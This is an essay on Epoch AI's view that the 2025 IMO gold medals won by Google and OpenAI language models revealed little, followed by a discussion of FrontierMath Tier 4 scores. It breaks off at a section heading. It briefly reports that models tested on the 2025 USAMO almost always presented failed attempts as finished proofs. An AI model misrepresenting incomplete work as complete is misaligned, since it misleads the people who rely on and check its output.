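# Epoch AI on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and the gap to research mathematics

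## The 2025 Olympiad and what Epoch AI expected from it

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries write proofs for six hard problems. AI developers also use it to test mathematical reasoning. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that a large language model (LLM), a general AI system that reads and writes text, had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, argued that the medals revealed very little about AI's progress, although many people saw them as a breakthrough. Before the contest, it had explained why a gold medal might reveal so little.

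Epoch AI also builds its own tests of mathematical ability, including FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, wrote both of its posts on the 2025 Olympiad. He also co-hosts the group's podcast, including the episode *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, a conversation with the mathematician Daniel Litt. Much of his work is reading AI proofs line by line and asking how the system arrived at them.

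### Six problems and a moving medal line

Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. They work alone, without books or calculators, and have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. The problems are labelled P1 to P6. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?* explains that P1 and P4 are meant to be the most accessible, P2 and P5 harder, and P3 and P6 the hardest. Markers give each solution a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point.

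The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* normally limit medals to half of the contestants and divide gold, silver and bronze roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The score needed for gold therefore depends on how the other contestants do. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*, the gold cutoff was 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, the highest since 2005. Four complete solutions, worth 28 points, would have won gold in 2021 but silver in 2024.

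Burnham compares problems across years using the ratings of Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) rates problems in steps of five, from 0 to about 50 in practice. A 5 is very easy by IMO standards. At 25, members of the strongest teams might start to have trouble, and Chen thinks problems rated above 35 are unsuitable for P2 or P5. He expects no country to get full marks on a 40. He calls a 50 "brutal" and estimates that perhaps five students at the whole contest would solve it. The ratings assume a well-trained student and count details that are easy to get wrong as part of the difficulty.

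The ratings are also Chen's personal opinion, as he insists. In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen (2024) regretted publishing them at all, mostly because students fought over the numbers and tied their pride to them. He still thought them fine as a rough guide for choosing practice problems, and Burnham needs only a rough guide. The bigger limitation is that the scale describes what humans find hard.

### Where AI stood before July 2025

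Google DeepMind held the AI record going into the 2025 Olympiad. Its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how two specialised systems together solved four of the six problems of the 2024 IMO, for 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the only geometry problem in 19 seconds, and AlphaProof solved P1, P2 and P6. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A language model proposes the next lines of a proof, a search explores the promising ones, and each proof that passes the check becomes training material. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problems it had not yet solved. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

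The impressive one was P6, which only five students solved and which Chen rates at 40. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of two equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take. A human solver proves general facts about f. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0). With some work, the solver can show that f never takes the same value twice, and hence that f(0) = 0. The solver can then show that f has an inverse and that f(−x) = −f⁻¹(x), so the task becomes counting the values of f(x) − f⁻¹(x). The answer is two.

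Burnham had gone through AlphaProof's solution in an earlier essay, *AlphaProof and the IMO*, and found almost none of this. After generating many candidate answers, the system took it as given that the answer was two, then repeatedly substituted particular values into the given condition, working through a very long list of cases. As far as he could tell, it proved nothing general about f. None of the seven solutions to P6 in the organisers' guide for markers looks like AlphaProof's.

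AlphaProof failed on P3 and P5, both from combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In P5, a snail has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and the last hides one monster, no column holds more than one, and the snail discovers a monster only by running into it. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. Trying the columns one by one guarantees success within 2,023 attempts, but the answer is three, and no standard theorem helps to find it. DeepMind's staff apparently needed more than a day just to express the problem in Lean. Chen rates the difficulty of P5 at 35, yet AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40, which is some evidence that different things are hard for machines and for students.

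Burnham had a low opinion of the P6 proof, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who marked the 2024 solutions with Joseph Myers, said that it was "very impressive" for a program to come up with a non-obvious construction of the kind he saw. Burnham thought more highly of the P2 proof. AlphaProof found the key idea, which is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1, and produced something close to the official solution he considered nicest. But o4-mini-high, a general OpenAI model, also produced a valid proof when Burnham gave it that idea as a hint.

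Without hints, LLMs were well behind. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven of them the 2025 USAMO, the US national contest, with the same format as the IMO and comparable difficulty. Each model tried each of the six problems four times, and experts with olympiad backgrounds marked the proofs. The top scorer, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, nearly all of them from P1 (7.0) and P4 (5.3). No model averaged one point on P2, P3, P5 or P6. The models almost always presented their failed attempts as finished proofs.

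Burnham summed this up as two problems out of six. He thought this was partly because the reinforcement learning that makes LLMs good at mathematics relies heavily on problems with short answers, which are easier to grade automatically than proofs. But there was already a sign that LLMs could do better. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, had solved P2 of the same USAMO, a problem with a MOHS rating of 30.

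### What would have counted as news

Every IMO problem requires rigour and a good command of olympiad technique. In a post Epoch AI published before the contest, Burnham wrote that the harder problems also require some mixture of abstraction, creativity and depth. Abstraction means deriving general truths about the objects in the problem, as a human solver does with the function in the 2024 P6. Creativity means coming up with something new when background knowledge does not suggest an approach. Depth is the number of steps. AlphaProof's proof of P6 had plenty of depth but very little abstraction or creativity, and Burnham suspected that most mathematicians would regard such grinding as a dead end for interesting problems.

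This is why he called medals "a fickle metric". If the six problems leaned towards geometry and long algebra, a machine could win gold through laborious calculation, even on a paper that most students found very hard. The same machine might miss gold on a paper with two hard combinatorics problems. By Chen's ratings, eight of the previous ten IMOs had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three had two that were at least as hard as the snail problem.

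A gold medal for AlphaProof might mean nothing new. Success in geometry would mean little for any system, since AlphaGeometry 2 was built for that one narrow domain and LLMs tend to convert the figure into coordinates and work through pages of algebra. An LLM that solved three or four problems would show steady improvement at writing proofs, which is useful to mathematicians but, in Burnham's view, not clearly more than that. If an LLM solved P3 or P6 through laborious calculation, that would be a leap in proof-writing only. He wanted to see a proof with real creativity, because that would bear on whether AI systems can go beyond the kinds of problem they trained on. Even then, one would have to check whether the key idea came from existing knowledge. Several LLMs had recognised that P3 of the 2025 USAMO was related to Gabriel graphs, a connection the organisers probably expected no contestant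 to make. Recognising it did not help them enough, but such knowledge could help more on another problem.

The framework is sensible, but its weakness is that someone has to judge which proofs are creative after seeing them. Burnham conceded that identifying grinding is partly a matter of knowing it when you see it. He proposed comparing AI proofs with the organisers' solution guides, but he also expected that if AlphaProof found a solution missing from the guide, it would probably be missing because it was uninteresting. That expectation puts original AI proofs at a disadvantage.

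### The results, and how the forecasts did

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reproduces the company's statements, according to which an experimental LLM worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved P1 to P5 and produced no solution to P6. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score, which came to 35 out of 42. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported the same score on the same five problems, also in natural language and within the time limit. IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) shows that three of the six British contestants finished with the same marks, five sevens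 and a zero.

The proofs were correct, but outsiders knew little about how the companies had obtained them. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, had said publicly that the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or the absence of human help. That matters a good deal for comparisons with students, but less for Burnham's question of whether an AI system could solve such problems at all. He had already dismissed AlphaProof's three days of computing as something that engineering would fix.

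His post contained four numerical forecasts.

| Forecast, in Burnham's words | Chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "AlphaProof winning a gold medal overall" | 70% | No verdict possible: Google published no AlphaProof score for 2025 |
| "AlphaProof impressing us with its creativity" | 5% | No verdict possible, for the same reason |
| "at least one LLM, most likely Deep Think, gets 3 IMO problems" | 60% | Two LLMs solved five: too low |
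| "a qualitatively creative solution or a solution to P3 or P6" from an LLM | 5% | Both LLMs solved P3: far too low |

Burnham made the AlphaProof odds conditional on Google releasing a result. He added in a note that they were closer to unconditional estimates for Google's best system of that type, but nobody outside Google can check those either. The nearest thing to evidence is a result from Harmonic, a company whose model also generates formal proofs. Burnham mentioned in his August follow-up, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), that this model solved the same five problems. That makes 70% look reasonable, but it doesn't settle the forecast, which was about a different system.

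The 60% forecast came true if "gets 3" means at least three, which is the natural reading. But Burnham added that the result would be a bronze or silver medal, so the range he had in mind did not include gold. Deep Think had already solved a third USAMO problem in May, beyond the two that other models could solve, so solving three at the IMO would have been little more than a repeat of that result.

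The last forecast is the serious miss. Only four problems lie outside P3 and P6, so an LLM with five complete solutions must have solved at least one of those two. Burnham's 5% was therefore also the highest probability he could have given to the result OpenAI and Google announced. In his defence, he had used position as shorthand for difficulty, and P3 turned out to be unusually easy for its position, with a rating of 25. But Chen's table, which was available to him, shows that at least one of P3 and P6 had a rating of 30 or below in three of the previous ten contests (2015, 2016 and 2023). Deep Think had just solved a problem rated 30. It would not necessarily solve every such problem, but a forecast of 10% to 15% would have been easy to defend.

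The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1. The two LLM forecasts score 0.53, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% on both would have scored 0.25. However, two overlapping questions are a very small sample, and prediction markets had also implied that gold was unlikely.

Burnham did not change his view on the creativity half of the 5% forecast. He wrote in August that all five solved problems had "a bit of a 'just do what's obvious' style". Alexander Wei of OpenAI had said nearly the opposite when he announced the result, that IMO problems demand "a new level of sustained creative thinking" compared with earlier tests.

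## Why Epoch AI said the gold medals taught little

Burnham thought the gold medals revealed little because of bad luck with the problems' difficulty. In the August post, he argued that the five problems the LLMs solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Success on the first five was therefore incremental progress, and failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. He didn't deny that the models might have new capabilities, but argued that nobody could tell from these six problems.

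### Nothing in the range that mattered

The post from Epoch AI gives Chen's difficulty ratings for the six problems, along with Burnham's verdict on the AI solutions.

| Problem | Area | MOHS rating | How the LLMs did, according to Burnham |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Struggled with the geometry, got through with a lot of algebra |
| P2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through a problem that is a grind for humans too |
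| P3 | Number theory | 25 | Took the straightforward human approach |
| P4 | Number theory | 15 | Took the straightforward human approach |
| P5 | Algebra | 15 | Took the straightforward human approach |
| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

In Chen's ratings, which go back to 2000, the only other contest with five or more problems rated 25 or below is the 2001 one. Only two earlier problems, Problem 6 in 2007 and Problem 6 in 2020, are rated 50.

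The gold medals taught little mainly because the 2025 contest had no problems with difficulty ratings between 25 and 50. Apart from 2001, every contest from 2000 to 2024 had at least one problem rated from 30 to 45. The hardest problems AI had solved were in that range: Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof an IMO problem rated 40. The LLMs therefore had no chance to show that they had caught up with AlphaProof.

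### What public models could already do

Burnham also thought that much of the ability had been visible for months. He had written in March that public models such as o3-mini seemed to have much of the raw material for the USAMO problem that Deep Think went on to solve. The 2025 IMO could test this view because MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, runs public models on new contests before the problems can leak into training data. Each model submits four solutions to every problem, and two human judges independently mark the anonymised proofs (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). For the IMO, a model wrote 32 attempts for each submission, or 128 per problem, and picked the best of each 32 by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament.

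Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models released before the contest. Burnham reports that it solved P3 in at least one of its four submissions and earned significant partial credit on P4 and P5, where MathArena attributed the lost points to fairly minor logical errors. But Scientific American reported that no public model produced a completely correct solution. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, a paper by UCLA researchers, quotes an average score of 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about 13 points out of 42, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. GPT-5, which came out after the contest, averaged 38.1%, also short of bronze.

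Those scores don't suggest that existing models could already win gold, but *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) shows how much better the same models could do with more support. The researchers wrote a program that has a model produce a proof, check it for errors and revise it, with no extra training. The program solved five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. The first two models predate the contest, so they could not have seen the problems in training. Burnham mentioned the Gemini result only in a note, but it is probably the best evidence he had, because it shows that a publicly available model could match the unreleased ones, given enough computing and a good checking procedure.

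### Doing what's obvious

Burnham also read the problems and the proofs. He found P1 perhaps the most interesting, although it is the easiest for humans. In this problem, a line is sunny if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. The points (a, b) where a and b are positive integers and a + b ≤ n + 1 form a triangle with n points along each side. For every n from 3 upwards, contestants had to work out how many lines can be sunny when n different lines cover all the points. The answer is zero, one or three, however large the triangle is.

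Chen (2025) gives a short proof in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*. There are 3(n − 1) points on the edge of the triangle. A line that does not run along a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n is 4 or more, 2n is smaller than 3(n − 1), so at least one line runs along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves the same problem on a triangle one size smaller. The number of sunny lines stays the same, because a line along a side is never sunny. Repeating this step reduces every case to n = 3, which has only six points and three lines.

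A student can see from a sketch that cutting off one side leaves a smaller triangle, but Google's and OpenAI's proofs both use paragraphs of algebra to show this. Burnham thinks LLMs lack anything like human spatial intuition, and he guessed that the new models just needed more thinking time to find a way around the geometry.

P3 was the hardest of the five for humans. It concerns functions f that turn positive integers into positive integers, with the property that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. Since the property holds for all pairs of numbers, the natural thing to do is to try convenient ones:

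1. Setting a = b = n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. So if p is prime, f(p) is a power of p.
2. If f(q) is greater than 1 for infinitely many primes q, a standard theorem about remainders (Fermat's little theorem) forces f(n) = n for every n. Otherwise f(q) = 1 for all large primes q, and setting a = p and b = q for a suitable large q gives f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
3. In that second case, suppose an odd prime p divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = p shows that p divides pⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is a power of 2.
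4. Setting a = n and b = 5 shows that f(n) divides 5ⁿ − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest that divides n, so f(n) ≤ 4n.

The function with f(4) = 16, f(n) = 2 for all other even n and f(n) = 1 for odd n has the required property and reaches the limit at n = 4, so c = 4. The AI proofs use the same approach with minor variations. Calling the second step "obvious" is a little generous, because the solver has to choose the large prime carefully, but well-trained contestants know the technique.

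P5 fits Burnham's description better. Alice and Bazza take turns choosing non-negative numbers. On her turns, Alice must keep the sum of all numbers chosen to at most λ times the number of turns so far. On his turns, Bazza must keep the sum of their squares to at most the number of turns so far. A player who cannot move loses. Bazza should always play the largest number he can. Alice should play zero until she can choose a number big enough to leave him without a move. Alice can force a win if λ is above 1/√2, and Bazza can if it is below.

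### The sixth problem

P6 is easy to state. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be laid on a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered.

The naive approach is to leave the diagonal uncovered and fill the rest of each row with strips. The first and last rows need one strip each and each of the others needs two, for a total of 4,048 strips. The minimum is 2,112, just over half that. Chen writes it as 2025 + 2·45 − 3, where 45 is √2025. For any n × n grid where n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3.

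A 4 × 4 grid shows where the saving comes from. The diagonal arrangement takes 6 tiles, but the formula gives 4 + 2·2 − 3 = 5. In the picture below, each letter is a tile and each dot is an uncovered square.

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Moving the gaps off the diagonal makes room for a large square tile in the middle. On the full grid, the same pattern has 44 × 44 = 1,936 square tiles, each 45 squares wide, and 176 smaller tiles around the edge, for a total of 2,112.

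Contestants had to find this pattern and then prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles. Burnham thought the problem required a lot of abstraction, creativity and depth. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that only 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on it and just 55 others scored any points. Burnham inferred from the marks that no LLM had even found the right number of tiles. He would have preferred a somewhat easier problem of the same kind.

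### How much the result should change anyone's mind

A calculation shows why. The numbers are only illustrative and do not come from Epoch AI. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new system can do hard olympiad problems, and an 80% chance that it can only do medium ones. A medium-level system would solve each of the first five problems with probability 0.9 and miss P6 with probability 0.99. A stronger system would solve each of the five with probability 0.98 and miss P6 with probability 0.85. The chance of getting the first five right and missing the sixth is then:

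- medium-level system: 0.9⁵ × 0.99 ≈ 0.58
- stronger system: 0.98⁵ × 0.85 ≈ 0.77

The result is only about 1.3 times as likely if the system is the stronger one, so the 20% should rise to about 25%.

Now suppose P6 had been rated 40, and the medium-level system would have solved it with probability 0.05 and the stronger one with probability 0.6. Solving all six problems would have raised the 20% to about 82%, while missing only P6 would have lowered it to about 14%. Either result would have been more informative than the actual one.

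But the conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 0.9. If a medium-level system had only a 0.7 chance on each of the five problems, the actual result would raise the 20% to about 54%, and the medals would be important news. It therefore matters how easily the AI systems that already existed could solve these problems.

MOHS ratings can't settle this, because they measure how hard problems are for humans. P1 has the lowest rating of the six, yet no public model solved it in MathArena's tests. It was hard for those models, and the experimental LLMs solved it. Burnham knew this but considered the algebra a workaround rather than a new ability. The UCLA result supports him, since the program solved P1 using models that had failed it in MathArena's tests. But the result also means 0.9 is reasonable only for a model with a lot of help, and the ratings alone would not have justified it.

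Epoch AI later tried to fill the gap between difficulty ratings of 25 and 50 by giving the public version of Deep Think two problems from the 2024 IMO, the snail problem (rated 35) and AlphaProof's P6 (rated 40). It failed both in all ten attempts. This version is weaker than the one that won gold (61% against 83% on the 2025 problems, by Google's figures), so the test doesn't show that the gold-medal model would have failed. But it does make it less likely that the gold-medal model could routinely solve hard problems. The failure on the snail problem is also some evidence against a conclusion in the same analysis, that AI may have nearly saturated problems rated 20 to 35, since the snail problem is in that range.

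### Reliability, and what OpenAI thought was new

Burnham did credit the models with one real accomplishment, which was producing five proofs without a logical gap when they could submit only one per problem. A system that solves each of these problems half the time would get all five right in about 3% of contests. With a 90% success rate per problem, it would get all five right in 59% of contests, and with a 98% rate, in about 90%. The medals are therefore much better evidence of reliability than of an ability to solve harder problems.

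Public models had trouble with reliability. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 scored 69% on the four hardest problems of the 2025 AIME, a US qualifying contest with short answers, although it solved each of them at least once in four attempts. A single submission can come from many attempts. Google's model explored many solutions in parallel, and OpenAI's also used parallel computing. But choosing the right proof from many candidates is part of being reliable, and a human reader usually has to do it.

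OpenAI's researchers thought the methods mattered more than the medal. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei argued that the best humans need about 100 minutes for an IMO problem, compared with 10 for an AIME problem and a few seconds for the grade-school questions that AI developers had used as a test not long before. He also stressed that IMO proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify, unlike the short answers used in most reinforcement learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei and his colleagues Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown said they had avoided Lean and other specialised tools because they wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. The core team was three people, and the final push took about two months. Shortly before it began to produce results, another OpenAI researcher had put the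 chance of gold at less than one in three.

They were also pleased with how their model failed on P6. It used a lot of computation and then gave "no answer". The LLMs in the USAMO tests had rarely admitted failure, and Brown said that mathematicians often complained to him about wrong answers that looked convincing.

Burnham and OpenAI disagreed less than their headlines suggest. Burnham found it interesting that LLMs could meet a standard that humans apply consistently but cannot automate, and thought this could matter far beyond mathematics. Wei said in the interview that hard combinatorics problems often need leaps of insight, and that models are better at problems with many smaller steps. This is close to what Burnham had already been saying, and hard to reconcile with Wei's announcement, which had emphasised creative thinking. Wei also estimated that a real research breakthrough takes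 around 1,500 hours of human work, a thousand times as much as an IMO problem.

The remaining disagreement is about how much reliability matters. Burnham's title, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, understates its importance. Someone who has to check every line of a proof will get far more use out of a model that is nearly always right than one that is right half the time, even if both can solve the same problems.

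### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, solved all six problems and got perfect scores at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit and could not intervene while the models worked. The IMO's organisers graded the proofs. This was more orderly than in 2025, when, according to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, there were no formal agreements or rules for AI participation.

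Richard Chen (2026) noted in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest of three in its family. Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42 out of 42.

At least one of the 2026 problems was a better test than the five that AI solved in 2025. In P3, Liu Bang marks up to n points on a stick of length 1, and then Xiang Yu marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu going first. Evan Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, shows that the most Liu can guarantee himself is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) of the stick, which he achieves by dividing it in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ. With one mark each, for example, he gets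 two thirds.

The hard part is showing that Xiang can always hold Liu to this amount. Chen's proof considers all 2ⁿ⁺¹ ways to select some of Liu's n + 1 pieces. Their total lengths all lie between 0 and 1, so two selections must differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Xiang can then cut those two selections into matching pairs, which cancel out when the players take turns. This counting argument is a standard olympiad tool, so it may not be the creativity that Burnham was hoping to see, but the more obvious strategy fails. In that strategy, Xiang either halves the longest piece at each step or cuts it so that one part matches the second longest. Chen lists this as a common failed approach and gives a stick on which it doesn't work.

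The perfect scores a year later are consistent with the August post, in which Burnham said that failing P6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. But people who took the 2025 medals as a sign that AI would soon master the IMO turned out to be right, even if solving five easy-to-medium problems gave them little reason to be confident.

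## FrontierMath and its Tier 4: what the scores measure

FrontierMath has hundreds of problems, ranging from undergraduate mathematics to short research projects, so it can separate models that get the same marks on the six problems of an IMO paper. However, it checks only the models' final answers.

### A number instead of a proof

More than 60 mathematicians helped develop the original problems. Besiroglu and colleagues required each one to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. Someone who hadn't done the mathematics was supposed to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private.

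One sample problem released at launch asks for a polynomial p of degree 19. The equation p(x) = p(y) describes a curve that always contains the line x = y. For most polynomials, the rest of the curve is a single piece. The solver must find a p whose curve splits into at least three pieces, not all of them lines. To make the answer unique, p must also be odd, have real coefficients, begin with x¹⁹ and contain the term −19x. The final answer is the value of p(19).

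The solution comes from a well-known family, the Chebyshev polynomials. After rescaling, the one of degree 19 satisfies p(t + 1/t) = t¹⁹ + 1/t¹⁹ for every t other than 0. Its curve splits into the line x = y and nine ellipses. To get p(19), one can start with 2 and 19 and repeatedly multiply the latest number by 19 and subtract the one before it, which gives 359, then 6,802, and so on. A model could submit this:

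```
def answer():
    a, b = 2, 19
    for _ in range(18):
        a, b = b, 19*b - a
    return b
```

The function returns the correct answer, 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179. A mathematician would also want a proof that no other polynomial meets the conditions, which requires substantial group theory. A model that recalls Chebyshev polynomials can skip this proof and still get full marks, whereas the IMO would give almost no credit for the number alone.

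IMO contestants work with pen and paper. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run Python programs while it thinks and use up to a million tokens, the fragments of text that LLMs read and write. Each answer earns one point or none. Epoch AI also considers web searches legitimate, since the problems are private and mathematicians look things up too. FrontierMath therefore rewards broad knowledge and computing much more than an olympiad does, and careful proof-writing much less.

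### The four tiers

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. A Chinese news article, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), compares Tier 1 to olympiad problems that allow more advanced tools. The article also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest Tier 3 problems might remain unsolved by AI for several years. When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of its problems.

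Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. For a two-day symposium, it asked mathematicians to prepare problems that depended on a technique from their own research. They were to do a few weeks of research and reduce the result to one answer that a program could check. According to Research in Poland (2025), people involved in the project believed that no mathematician could solve all 50.

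When Tier 4 came out, AI models had solved three of the problems across all their attempts. 量子位 notes that those solutions relied on assumptions that were true but poorly justified. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and it commissioned and owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access in the original version to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them, and to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI did not share the rest.

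This is a conflict of interest, because OpenAI can study questions that Epoch AI uses to compare it with its rivals. The withheld problems provide a check. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it didn't have. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the figures were 25% and 55%. If the models had memorised solutions, they should have scored higher on the problems OpenAI had. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher where OpenAI had the solutions (52% against 42%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

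The check would miss subtler advantages, such as training on similar problems, because those would raise both scores. But a model can evidently do very well without having seen the private problems, since Anthropic has no access to them and its Claude Fable 5 later scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4.

### Tier 4 scores from 2025 to 2026

Scores on the two versions of Tier 4 are not comparable, because Epoch AI corrected or removed many problems in June 2026. The first version had 48 private problems and the second has 41.

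| When | Model | Version | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | First | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | First | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | First | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | First | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second | 34 of 41 | 83% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Second | 36 of 41 | 88% |
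| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Second | 40 of 41 | 98% |

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the July figure, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores on the second version. The table does not include Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents. According to AgentWiki, it scored 48% on the first version, compared with 19% for the model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

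One problem is worth about two percentage points, so small leads mean little. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by a single problem in October 2025. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro a second time, it again solved six problems, but only four were the same as in the first run. The rise in scores from 13% to 38% in about five months is far too big for such luck to explain.

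GPT-6 Astra also solved the last remaining problem, so AI models have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. After 14 months, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

### Repeated attempts and the 70% ceiling

A score from one run depends on both which problems a model can solve and how often it solves them. Burnham tried to separate the two in October 2025, using the 290 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) uses pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Since guessing almost never works on FrontierMath, a single success is good evidence that a problem is within reach.

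He ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Share | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of attempts raised GPT-5's pass@N by roughly a percentage point less than the doubling before, and Burnham concluded that the score would probably level off below 50%. Some evidence from other tests had suggested that pass@N rises by about the same amount with every doubling, in which case enough attempts would eventually solve every problem. Burnham also picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none.

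He then pooled these runs with 95 others, mostly by different models. Together, the runs had solved 165 problems, or 57%. The models had similar strengths, since 140 of the 165 problems had been solved by at least two of his six groups of runs. ChatGPT Agent was the exception. It had solved 14 problems that no other system had, and it was the only one that could search the web.

To estimate a ceiling, Burnham added one percentage point for further runs of GPT-5, six for further runs of ChatGPT Agent and another six for all the other models, bringing the total to 70%. He acknowledged that the last six points were a guess. He attributed 10 of the remaining 30 points to errors in the problems and concluded that about 20% of FrontierMath was likely out of reach for the models of the time.

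Even without errors, "out of reach" would be imprecise. Burnham imagined a ten-step problem where a model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,024 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. He would still count that problem as within reach, but the model would usually fail to solve it in 132 attempts.

The study's most useful idea is a way to interpret later record scores. If a new model improves on the 165 problems already solved at least once, the model is more reliable, which is also what the IMO medals mainly showed. Gains on the other problems would mean AI can do something new.

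Epoch AI's records for Tier 4 allow the same comparison. Models had solved 13 of its problems before GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 11 of those and four more, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. That result reflects both reliability and new ability. GPT-5.4 Pro set the next record in March with 18 problems, only one of which no model had solved before, so the improvement was almost entirely in reliability.

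### Errors in two problems out of five

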